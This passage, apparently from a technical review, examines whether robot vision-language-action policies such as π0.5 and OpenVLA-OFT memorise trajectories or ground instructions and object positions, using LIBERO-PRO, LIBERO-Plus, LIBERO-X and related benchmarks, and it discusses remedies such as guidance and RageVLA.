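| 28 cm | 11% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 must be adjusting its movement to what its cameras show, over a limited range, rather than only replaying stored movements. The fixed routine of Allada and colleagues failed in every trial once its stored point was 4 cm off, whereas π0.5 still succeeded in 60% of episodes with the target moved 14 cm. The same copy of π0.5 succeeded in only 20% of episodes in the swap test. That test puts another object in the target's old place, and the arm may go to that object instead, while the sliding test leaves the old place empty.

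#### Absent objects and joined tasks

*LIBERO-PRO* also shows single episodes from the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The policy still succeeded when a similar bottle that was not in the training set replaced the salad dressing. It made the same movement for a can of alphabet soup, for an instruction of meaningless letters, and when the object was gone. These episodes are illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

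Another test combines two learned tasks. The policy could put the bowl on the stove, and it could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when told to do both in sequence. *LIBERO-PRO* takes this as evidence that the policy replays training movements without understanding the task.

Another plausible explanation is that the arm begins the second task above the stove, where it has just placed the bowl, instead of in its usual starting pose from training. Policies can be very sensitive to that pose. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changing only the arm's starting pose cut π0's success rate from 94% to 7%. Returning the arm to its usual pose between the two tasks would show whether the policy fails to combine them or only fails at the transition.

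#### Two problems with the scores

All the policies also scored close to zero when *LIBERO-PRO* changed the task, for example by naming a different object. A software error may explain some of these low scores. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the benchmark's code takes the instruction from a file name, and the changed tasks keep their old file names. With a typical evaluation script, the policy therefore receives the old instruction and is marked as failing when it follows it. They cite a re-evaluation of π0.5 in which supplying the new instruction raised the score from 4% to 26%, which is still low.

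The overall LIBERO-PRO score, by contrast, overstates how well a policy generalises. It averages all the tests, including those that change only colours or wording, which a policy can pass by repeating its training movements. OpenVLA scored 0.52 overall, even though it scored zero whenever objects traded places or the task changed.

### LIBERO-Plus: milder changes and more training data

Fei and colleagues tested more policies on seven kinds of change, including camera angle, lighting and object layout. Layout changes lowered scores much less than in LIBERO-PRO. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97% to 77%, and π0 fell from 94% to 70%. UniVLA had the worst result among the stronger policies, falling from 95% to 34%.

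One reason is that the layout score combines scenes that add unfamiliar objects with scenes that move the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, extra objects made little difference to π0, UniVLA and three other policies, but moving the target lowered success substantially. The moves also had to preserve relations in the instruction, which limited how far the target could go. For example, a bowl "next to the cookie box" had to stay next to it.

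Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised where targets stand, but their camera results make this less certain. With a different camera angle, π0 fell from 94% to 16%, although no object had moved relative to the arm. A policy this sensitive to the camera angle might also fail on a moved object because the image is unfamiliar. However, OpenVLA-OFT dropped only 5 points with new background textures, and several policies dropped little with the extra objects, so they could tolerate many visible changes that left the target in place.

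The researchers then generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with changed camera angles, but only from 69% to 78% with changed layouts. *LIBERO-X* suggests that layouts improved less because the new data reuses LIBERO's original arm movements with different images. New images of an old movement can teach a policy to handle a new camera angle, but not to reach for an object in a new place.

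π0.5 has since reached 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus overall, the highest of the 14 policies in a comparison in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). That figure averages all seven kinds of change, so it is no guide to how π0.5 handles moved objects.

### LIBERO-X and LIBERO-Gen

Wang and colleagues changed the training set as well as the test. Their LIBERO-X has 2,520 new human demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene supports six tasks on average, compared with 2.6 in LIBERO, so the task can no longer be identified from the scene's appearance alone. In one kitchen, the robot may have to close a drawer, put the green bowl in it or put the yellow bowl on a plate.

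The test has five levels, and each level keeps the changes from the levels before it:

| Level | What it adds | π0.5 | Average of five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2% | 39.4% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% | 29.6% |
| 3 | Rearranged scenes, including targets that trade places with other objects | 36.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and objects | 24.1% | 11.5% |
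| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% | 8.2% |

The largest drop comes at Level 3, where objects swap places. π0.5 still keeps 55% of its Level 1 success there, compared with about a fifth of its original score in LIBERO-PRO's swap test. Training on several tasks per scene may explain the smaller drop, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The low score at Level 1 is not evidence of memorisation, because the objects have hardly moved. The tasks are harder, each has only about four demonstrations, and the policy gets only 10% more time than people took on average. Wang and colleagues found that success rose as the time limit was extended to about 1.3 times the human average.

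Wang and colleagues also tested the OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on LIBERO-Plus, which scored 0.9% at Level 1. The same kind of policy scored 29.0% after training on LIBERO-X. They attribute the higher score to the variety of movements in their data, but the comparison doesn't isolate variety, because only the second policy had trained on the LIBERO-X tasks and scenes.

LIBERO-Gen, the benchmark in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, defines its tests by how they relate to the training data. One level draws new examples from the same distribution, a second recombines familiar elements, and a third moves to a different domain. This makes it clearer whether a low score comes from new combinations or from something entirely unfamiliar. π0.5 was again the best policy, scoring 64.0% on spatial recombination but 21.2% on task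 recombination, a difference that a single average would hide.

### RageVLA: giving the policy a list of positions

Singh and Kanjilal tried to remove the shortcut altogether. They began with LIBERO's human demonstrations, moved the objects, and calculated how the arm's path had to change. Suppose $T_o$ describes an object's original position and orientation, $\tilde{T}_o$ its new ones, and $T_e$ the gripper's at some moment in the demonstration. The gripper's new position and orientation are then

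$$\tilde{T}_e = \tilde{T}_o \, T_o^{-1} \, T_e$$

The formula keeps the gripper's movement the same relative to the object. If a bowl moves 20 cm to the left and turns by 90 degrees, the part of the path that grasps the bowl does too. A program joins the adjusted parts, runs the result in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. In about 70% of attempts, objects could be placed anywhere within the arm's reach. The whole process produced 132,610 training demonstrations, few of which had the original layout.

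RageVLA also changes the policy's input. Most VLAs have to extract object positions from image features, but RageVLA uses a separate network to find the objects and list their identities and positions, with a typical position error of 0.27 cm. A second network uses this list, the camera images and the instruction to predict the movements. The smaller version has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5.

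On LIBERO-PRO's swap test, RageVLA has the best scores so far among trained policies, apart from a tie with π0.5 on the Goal suite:

| Policy | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| X-VLA | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| π0.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| RageVLA, small | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
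| RageVLA, large | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Both versions still score 0.96 on the unaltered tasks, so about a third of their success disappears when objects trade places.

ASPIRE, which Singh and Kanjilal describe for comparison, does better still by using a large language model to write and debug a separate program for each task. With its strongest language model, its success rate on moved objects is close to 100%. But ASPIRE uses its own test layouts and additional inputs, such as depth measurements, so the scores are not directly comparable. With the two most successful language models in one comparison, writing a program took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task.

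#### Does RageVLA use the positions?

A policy with this much training data could still have stored a movement for each type of layout. To check, Singh and Kanjilal gave RageVLA false positions, assigning each object on the list the position of another object but leaving the camera images unchanged. On the Object suite, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% in the original layout and from 96.5% to 3% in the swapped layout. If the policy had been replaying movements based on how the scene looked, the false list would have made little difference.

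Removing the list gave a less clear result. The policy did as well as before in the original layout but fell to 69% in the swapped one. Without the list it must rely on the images, and it evidently does this better when the objects are in their usual places. The policy may therefore still be somewhat familiar with the original layout, even though it usually follows the list when it has one.

Random placement during training could have produced any of the swapped layouts, which also explains RageVLA's high scores. Broad placement randomisation and explicit positions were together enough to handle new layouts in LIBERO's scenes, but Singh and Kanjilal did not test the two changes separately and trained each version only once. The network that finds objects also needed exact labels from the simulator and recognises only LIBERO's objects.

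### Other reasons to fail when objects move

*LIBERO-PRO* infers from the collapse that policies had memorised their training movements. But a policy can also fail because the new place is out of reach, because its training included no movements to that place, or because it processes the changed image incorrectly.

Some of the test scenes were impossible. In the sliding test, Singh and Kanjilal found that a 35 cm shift in one direction put the target beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other direction, the shift put the basket off the table in four tasks, and one file didn't load. Leaving out these episodes raised RageVLA's success at 35 cm from 45% to 83% in the first direction and from 26% to 52% in the second. π0.5 stayed at zero in both. At 28 cm in the first direction, every episode was possible, and RageVLA succeeded in 87% of them while π0.5 succeeded in 11%. Reach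 therefore can't explain most of π0.5's failures.

A lack of practice is harder to rule out. RageVLA was trained to grasp objects all over the table, while π0.5's LIBERO demonstrations covered only a few places. π0.5 might recognise the target in its new place and still be unable to move the arm there. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a similar problem in its own system, whose movement network adapts poorly to placements outside its training data. Allada and colleagues supplied true positions to a hand-written routine and showed that the arm can do the task. That doesn't settle whether π0.5 lacked practice, because the routine can already move to any coordinates.

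A better control is to move the target to a place where the policy has already learned to grasp something else. The Object suite allows this test because it has two training places, and OpenVLA failed it by going to the wrong place. The evidence that a policy memorised movements is therefore strongest for OpenVLA, although it is uncertain how Pang and colleagues reset the scenes.

The evidence is weaker for π0.5, which follows a target for some distance and succeeds almost perfectly in a few swapped layouts but fails completely in others. To find out whether it heads for the target's old place or fails only at the grasp, researchers could repeat the swap test using only places that π0.5 reached for in training, and record which object the gripper approaches first.

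## Blanked and swapped instructions in an unchanged scene

Moving an object tests whether a policy looks for it. Researchers can also leave every object in place and change only the instruction, either by deleting it or by replacing it with a request for a different task. These changes test whether the policy's choice of task depends on the instruction at all.

### When the image gives away the task

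A policy needs the instruction only if the image leaves some doubt about the task. The conditional entropy of the instruction $\ell$ given the image $v$ measures that doubt in bits. For a single scene it is

$$H(\ell \mid v) = -\sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid v)\,\log_2 p(\ell \mid v)$$

where $p(\ell \mid v)$ is the share of the scene's demonstrations that carry instruction $\ell$. If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, that share is 1 and the entropy is $-1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If the scene has ten equally common tasks, the entropy is $-10 \times 0.1 \times \log_2 0.1 \approx 3.32$ bits. Unequal numbers lower it quickly. A scene with 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration each of two others has only 0.53 bits, compared with 1.58 for three equally common tasks.

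*LangForce* uses this quantity to limit what a policy can gain from reading:

$$I(a; \ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction helps predict the demonstrator's action $a$ once the image is known. It also equals how much seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction, so it can't exceed the uncertainty left by the image alone. When it is zero bits, a policy that ignores the instruction can imitate the demonstrations as well as one that uses it.

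Training data with zero entropy fit a policy that reads the instruction and one that ignores it equally well. Which one training produces depends on the network and on what it learned before. *LangForce* therefore goes too far in concluding that zero entropy prevents the policy from learning to depend on the instruction beyond what the image already shows.

In LIBERO's Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the entropy at the start of an episode is 3.32 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most 10% of episodes on average, because whatever it does fits only one of the ten instructions. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, the arrangement of objects largely identifies the task, so the entropy is close to zero.

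### Removing the instruction

The success rates below come from two kinds of test that remove instructions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions at test time from three policies that had been trained with them. *LangForce* instead trained a separate copy of its baseline policy without instructions.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
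|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 97.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed at test | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Removed at test | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | Present | 96.8% | 98.8% | 85.2% | 95.8% |
| π0 | Removed at test | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| LangForce baseline | Present | 97.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 97.4% |
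| LangForce baseline | Absent in training and test | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |

Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT averages 69.1% over the four suites and π0.5 averages 51.7%. These averages include three suites in which a policy can infer most tasks from the scene, and one, Goal, in which it can infer none. On Goal, three of the four policies score almost exactly 10%, the rate expected from a policy that doesn't know which of the ten tasks it was given.

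Training without instructions shows how well a policy can score from the scene alone. Deleting the instructions at test time shows how a particular policy performs without them, but an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input. π0's average of 18.5% could mean that it depends heavily on the words, or that the unfamiliar input disrupts it. Even heavy dependence on the words would not show that π0 uses them to find the named object, since a policy that uses the sentence to retrieve a stored movement also needs the sentence.

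Outside LIBERO, *LangForce* compared versions with and without language on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen scenes. As described earlier, the version without language scored 44.6% and the version with language scored 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The result was very different when both versions were trained on recordings of real robots and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look unlike the recordings. The version without language scored close to 0%, which *LangForce* treats as key evidence that standard policies rely on vision as a shortcut. However, the standard version, which received instructions, scored 55.2% on the same test, so it had learned to make some use of them.

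The blank-instruction test in LIBERO-Plus suggested a general neglect of language. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with an empty instruction as with the original one. When they asked for a different object in the same scenes, success fell nearly to zero. In one recording, the instruction was for butter, but the arm put the alphabet soup in the basket, as it had in training. They concluded that the policy behaves like one that has no language input. This also fits the LIBERO-PRO episode in which a policy completed its task when the instruction was a string of meaningless letters.

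### Asking for something else

A policy can choose the wrong object in a swap test but not in a removal test, where the instruction is blank. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 feasible new tasks in LIBERO's existing layouts. Fifteen name an object that was only background in training, ten name a different grocery, ten require a longer sequence with new targets, and fifteen name an object absent from the LIBERO demonstrations.

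They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the policy completed the named task, then recorded the same two outcomes for the scene's original task. The gripper can touch one object after the other, so one episode can count for both.

| Policy | Touches named object | Completes named task | Touches original target | Completes original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
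| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

The low scores in the first two columns could have several causes, including object names that the policy was not trained on. The last column is more informative because it shows that OpenVLA-OFT carried out the old task in more than three quarters of episodes. Failure to understand an unfamiliar request would not by itself explain that.

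The original target also seems to attract the arm. When Fang and colleagues removed that object from the 15 scenes with background targets, the three policies touched the named object in 64.4% of episodes on average, up from 39.0%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. Part of this gain may only be because there are fewer ways to go wrong with fewer objects in the scene. Removing a different object from the same scenes would provide the missing control.

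### The cue-conflict study, suite by suite

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports the largest swap test, with 21,350 episodes of OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 of π0.5. The test borrows a method from the psychology of perception, in which experimenters make two cues disagree and observe which one the subject follows. Here the cues are the scene and the instruction.

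Xie and Alanwar started each episode from the saved state of one task and gave the arm the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They used six versions of the instruction: the original sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words only, random letters, and an empty string. A program checked the goal conditions of every task, so it could identify which task the arm had completed, even if it was the wrong one.

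| Policy and test | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, completes the swapped task | 97% | 0–1% | No swap possible |
| OpenVLA-OFT, success with unreadable words | 10–13% | 97–100% | 61–64% |
| π0.5, completes the swapped task | 97% | 28% | No swap possible |
| π0.5, success with unreadable words | 7–12% | 62–72% | 76–79% |

On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT needed most of the instruction. It completed the requested task in 74% of swapped episodes when given only the content words and in 67% when some words were missing. When the instruction was gibberish or blank, it performed a default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded only when that was the requested task.

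On the Object suite, the same kind of policy completed the scene's own task in 97% to 100% of swapped episodes. The Spatial suite allows no swaps because all ten of its tasks have the same goal, a bowl on the plate. A single policy trained on all four suites completed 98% of swapped tasks on Goal and none on Object. The contrast between those two suites therefore did not come from using a separate OpenVLA-OFT policy for each suite.

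The 97% on Goal rules out a policy that uses only the scene, but the policy could still be matching each of ten sentences to one of ten stored movements. This is because "turn on the stove" in a scene saved for the bowl task is almost exactly what the policy saw when it was trained on the stove task.

#### How this fits with LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues concluded that policies tend to ignore instructions completely, yet OpenVLA-OFT obeyed 97% of swapped instructions on the Goal suite. The findings agree when the suites are considered separately. Fei and colleagues replaced the targets on the Object suite, where Xie and Alanwar also found that the instruction had no effect. LIBERO-Plus reports the same split for reworded instructions. OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on Object but 53.2% on Goal, a gap that is not visible in its overall score of 79.5%.

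LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, states that a blank instruction made OpenVLA-OFT significantly worse only on the Long suite. But Fang and colleagues measured 85.0% success on Long and 10.0% on Goal, and Xie and Alanwar describe LIBERO-Plus's own result as a loss of most of the success on Goal. The statement in LIBERO-Plus is probably a mistake, because the ten Goal tasks share one scene and only the instruction specifies which one to do.

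#### A coloured square that the policy ignored

If zero entropy is enough to make a policy ignore language, researchers should be able to cause the problem deliberately. Xie and Alanwar trained OpenVLA on the Goal demonstrations after adding a small coloured square to the corner of every main-camera image. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, which reduced the entropy from 3.32 bits to zero.

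When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy trained with squares followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a control policy trained without them. When the instruction was unreadable, the first policy completed the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes.

Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the base model already connected words with actions. The words were enough to fit the demonstrations, so there was little pressure during training to learn a second connection, from colours to tasks. A square that takes up less than 2% of the image may also be too easy to overlook, whereas the arrangement of groceries in the Object suite fills the table. Either way, low entropy makes it possible for a policy to neglect the instruction but doesn't guarantee that it will.

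π0.5 supports the same conclusion. On the Object suite, where the words were also redundant in training, swapped instructions changed its behaviour without making it reliable. It completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the scene's own task in 30% and neither in 42%.

### A reach that the instruction triggers

Success rates don't show where the arm goes when an episode fails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed for six VLAs on five Object tasks in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, which had been in a different position in its own training scene.

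The table counts where the gripper first closed. It leaves out the few closes that landed elsewhere.

| Policy (episodes per test) | Object moved: at its old place | Object moved: on the object | New request: on the original target | New request: at the requested object's old place | New request: on the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (100) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA (100) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
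| SmolVLA (200) | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST (200) | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 (200) | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 (200) | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

When the object moves, five of the policies behave the same way, because the scene and the instruction are both associated with its old location. A new request shows which of the two each policy relies on. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA repeat the movement they learned for the scene. The three π policies go to the location they learned for the instruction, even though another object is now there.

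A policy can pass a swap test like the one on the Goal suite by using the instruction to look up a memorised reach, because that reach ends in the right place. The error shows only when the object is away from its memorised place. This happens when the object is moved, or when the same groceries are rearranged from one scene to the next, as in the Object suite.

Even then, a test that records only whether the arm succeeded or did the original task can misidentify the error. In training, each of the ten Object targets sat in one of two places, so four of the other nine targets share a place with any scene's own target. If the instruction names one of those four, a policy that looks up the named object's remembered place would send the arm to the original object. LIBERO-CF would count that as following the scene. This may be why π0 touched the original target in 59% of LIBERO-CF's Object episodes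 but never closed on it in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

The shared places may also help explain why π0.5 completed 28% of the swapped Object tasks in Xie and Alanwar's tests but closed on the requested object in only 1% of episodes here. Xie and Alanwar used every valid swap, including any in which the named object was in its remembered place. They also tested a different public copy of π0.5, so the cause is uncertain.

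#### Does π0.5 see the object?

LIBERO-PRO did not establish whether π0.5 heads for a moved target's old location or fails only at the grasp. π0.5 closed its gripper at the old location in 121 of 200 episodes, which largely answers that question. Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the model had failed to find the object or had found it and gone elsewhere.

For nine moved objects, π0.5's attention from the object's name to the object in the main camera's image averaged 6.4 times the image average. For the four other policies measured, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5. π0.5 could evidently connect the name with the object's new position, but attention alone doesn't show that this information affects the arm.

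To test that, they blocked two routes from the words to the movement:

- **Through the image.** The parts of the network that represent the image read the instruction, and the part that generates movements then reads the image. Blocking this route reduced reaches to the moved object from 29 in 200 episodes to none.
- **Directly.** The part that generates movements reads the instruction itself. Blocking this route raised the same count from 29 to 64.

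The 29 is lower than the 42 in the table because it excludes objects moved to another task's training position, where a memorised movement could have reached them by chance.

π0.5 therefore uses what it sees, but the direct route pulls the arm back towards the remembered place. In the original scenes, it reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot there, so neither the training data nor the standard test can reveal the conflict. In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches to moved objects, which fits its weak attention to them.

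### Remedies and their gains

#### Amplifying the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues propose counterfactual action guidance, which compares two predictions at each step. One comes from the normal policy, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and the other from a policy without the instruction, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The method exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

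With $\omega = 1$, nothing changes. Suppose the policy would move the arm 4 cm to the left given only the scene, and 2 cm to the left given the instruction as well. With $\omega = 3$, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, the arm moves 2 cm to the right. For the π policies, $\omega$ is 1.5.

The prediction without words can come from the same policy with a blank instruction, or from a second network trained on images alone. On LIBERO-CF, using the blank instruction raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and using the second network raised it to 46.3%. With the second network, π0.5's completions of the original task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, while its success rose by less, from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

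On a real arm, the average gain in success was 17.2 points. Those experiments also tested the simpler remedy of adding demonstrations of the neglected tasks. With 20 demonstrations of the main task and none of the others, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials on four neglected tasks. One demonstration of each neglected task raised this to 8, and two raised it to 22. Guidance raised the three totals to 8, 20 and 30, but two demonstrations without guidance did slightly better than one with it.

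Guidance works badly when the instruction itself triggers the memorised reach. When Zhang and colleagues applied the blank-instruction version to π0.5, the robot reached for the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. Most of the gripper's first closures were on the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Success on the unaltered LIBERO tasks also fell, from 96.7% to 87.7%.

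#### Changing what training rewards

*LangForce* changes the training objective to favour actions that reveal the instruction. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)} = \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

The method tries to increase the logarithm of this ratio. The right-hand side is large when an observer could guess the instruction much better from the image and action together than from the image alone. To estimate both cases, the method adds 64 learned tokens that pass information to the movement network. In one branch, the tokens come before the instruction and can use only the image, while in the other they come after it and can use both the image and the instruction. Only the second branch runs at test time, so the robot needs no extra computation.

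Success on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The extra tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of that gain. Success on RoboCasa rose from 47.8% to 52.6%, and in 120 trials with four kinds of vegetable on a real table, successes rose from 71 to 97. Because these are success rates, some of the gain may come from better grasping.

The explanation for the gain is also less certain than the gain itself. The training term uses tokens from the branch that receives only the image, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. The term may help in another way, for example by keeping the model's language ability in use. If the image fully determines the instruction, $p(\ell \mid v)$ is already 1 and the ratio can't rise above 1. *LangForce* recommends collecting scenes with several possible tasks as the long-term solution.

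BayesVLA, the method in Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, divides the policy into two parts:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\, L(\ell \mid v, a)$$

The prior $\pi^p$ learns from images and actions what the robot could do in the scene. A second training stage trains $L$ to estimate how well each possible action fits the instruction. For grasping, the prior is an existing model that proposes many grasps across the table, and the language part chooses among them using the instruction, which supplies information the image can't. Xu and colleagues report better generalisation than existing methods to unseen instructions, objects and environments, both in simulation and on real robots.

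Following instructions better does not necessarily help a model handle moved objects. APT, a later method from several of the same researchers, pretrains the network that generates movements. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, APT reached the requested target more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%), but less often when objects moved (54.9% against 62.6%).

#### Treating the two routes separately

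Zhang and colleagues use their blocking experiment as a correction. π0.5 produces a movement by refining random noise in small steps, and $v$ here stands for the direction of one step. They calculate how that direction changes when they block the route through the image ($v_g$) or the direct route ($v_d$), and then use

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

This strengthens the pull towards the object the policy sees and removes the pull towards the remembered place. On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with swapped positions, π0.5 reached the target first in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the unaltered tasks, success fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

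The correction changes no weights and adds no demonstrations, so the policy could already carry out the movements. Many of π0.5's failures with moved objects therefore can't be due to a lack of practice at the new places. Barbecue sauce was an exception. Attention from its name hardly favoured the right bottle, and neither strengthening the visual route nor suppressing the direct one helped the arm reach it.

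## Picking among five objects: from nearly fixed to fully random placement

The LIBERO tests mostly moved objects after training, so a policy could fail because its demonstrations had never covered the new places. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) varied the placement during training as well. They built a picking task with four degrees of random placement and retrained the policy for each one. In a separate test, they held out some pairings of object and place.

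### One movement and three scores

A simulated robot arm faces a table holding an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker. Each instruction is "grasp the" followed by the name of one of these objects. Every task requires the same kind of movement, so the instruction only determines which object to grasp. The policy receives images of the table from a fixed camera and a camera on the arm's wrist.

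The demonstrations come from agents trained by reinforcement learning that receive the objects' exact positions instead of images. These agents succeed in 85% to 98% of episodes, and Emukpere and colleagues kept only the successful ones. Because no person had to steer the arm, the researchers could record up to 100,000 demonstrations of 2.5 seconds each.

They scored every episode in three ways:

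- **Success:** the arm holds the named object at the end.
- **Grasp-anything:** the arm grasps some object, right or wrong, at any point.
- **Reach:** the gripper ends within 5 cm of the named object.

At the first three placement levels, each object has its own region of the table and appears at a random point inside it. The regions measure 4 by 6 cm (small jitter, about as much variation as in LIBERO), 8 by 12 cm (medium) and 12 by 16 cm (large). At the fourth level (full random), objects can appear anywhere on a 35 by 50 cm surface, as long as they don't collide. Remembering roughly where the apple appears can therefore help a policy at the first three levels but not at the fourth.

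Emukpere and colleagues tested SmolVLA, a small VLA with 0.45 billion parameters, at all four levels. They lacked the computing power to do the same for the much larger π0.5, so they tested it only at large jitter and full random placement. Each row below comes from 100 episodes.

| Policy | Placement | Demonstrations | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Small jitter | Similar to LIBERO | 90% | 98% | 100% |
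| SmolVLA | Medium jitter | 500 | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | Medium jitter | 1,000 | 42% | 54% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Large jitter | 1,000 | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Large jitter | 5,000 | 48% | 55% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Full random | 10,000 | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | Full random | 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| π0.5 | Large jitter | 1,000 | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5 | Large jitter | 5,000 | 18% | 22% | 67% |
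| π0.5 | Full random | 10,000 | 4% | 13% | 11% |
| π0.5 | Full random | 100,000 | 6% | 15% | 16% |

SmolVLA's success drops sharply twice, once between small and medium jitter and again between large jitter and full random placement. Enlarging the region from medium to large jitter hardly matters, as success only falls from 42% to 41% with 1,000 demonstrations at each level.

Both drops are far too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences could be. With 100 episodes, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so all of SmolVLA's gains in success rate from extra data could be noise. Emukpere and colleagues tried several training settings for each condition and reported the best result, which tends to raise scores slightly.

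With fully random placement, SmolVLA did no better when given ten times as many demonstrations, but it may not have trained for any longer. The default run for this setting draws 128 samples in each of 30,000 steps, or 3.84 million in total, while 100,000 demonstrations contain about 5 million time steps. If SmolVLA had the same default run on the larger dataset, it never trained on part of the data. In that case, the experiment shows that more variety doesn't help at a fixed amount of training, but it doesn't test whether longer training would.

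Much larger efforts with randomised data have had better results. In *GraspVLA*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) pretrained a grasping policy on a billion frames of synthetic data, about a hundred times the 10 million images used here. According to the survey *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026), the policy also learned from images with boxes drawn around objects, and could grasp new categories of object. Either the scale or the direct training in finding objects may explain the better results.

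### What a remembered region can achieve

The 100% reach at large jitter does not by itself show that SmolVLA finds the named object, because the 5 cm tolerance is large compared with the regions. Working out how well a blind policy would do helps interpret the result.

A policy that went to the centre of the named object's region without using its cameras would always end within 5 cm of the object at small jitter, because even the region's corners are only 3.6 cm from the centre. If positions are uniform within each region, it would get that close in 73% of episodes at medium jitter and 41% at large jitter. (The middle object doesn't move at small jitter. If it also stayed fixed at the higher levels, the figures would be 79% and 53%.) SmolVLA's 93% and 100% are well above this, so it must have used its cameras to correct its aim. π0.5's 60% at large jitter is much weaker evidence that it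 did the same.

The arm could still begin its correction from a remembered region. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO's Object suite. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm went to the remembered slot and tracked whichever object was now there, in all nine trials. Zhang and colleagues offer a possible reason. In π0.5, the part that generates movements attended less to the requested object when the gripper was further away, especially through the wrist camera. Such close-range vision can guide the arm to the requested object once it is nearby, but will guide it to the wrong object if it has gone to the wrong place.

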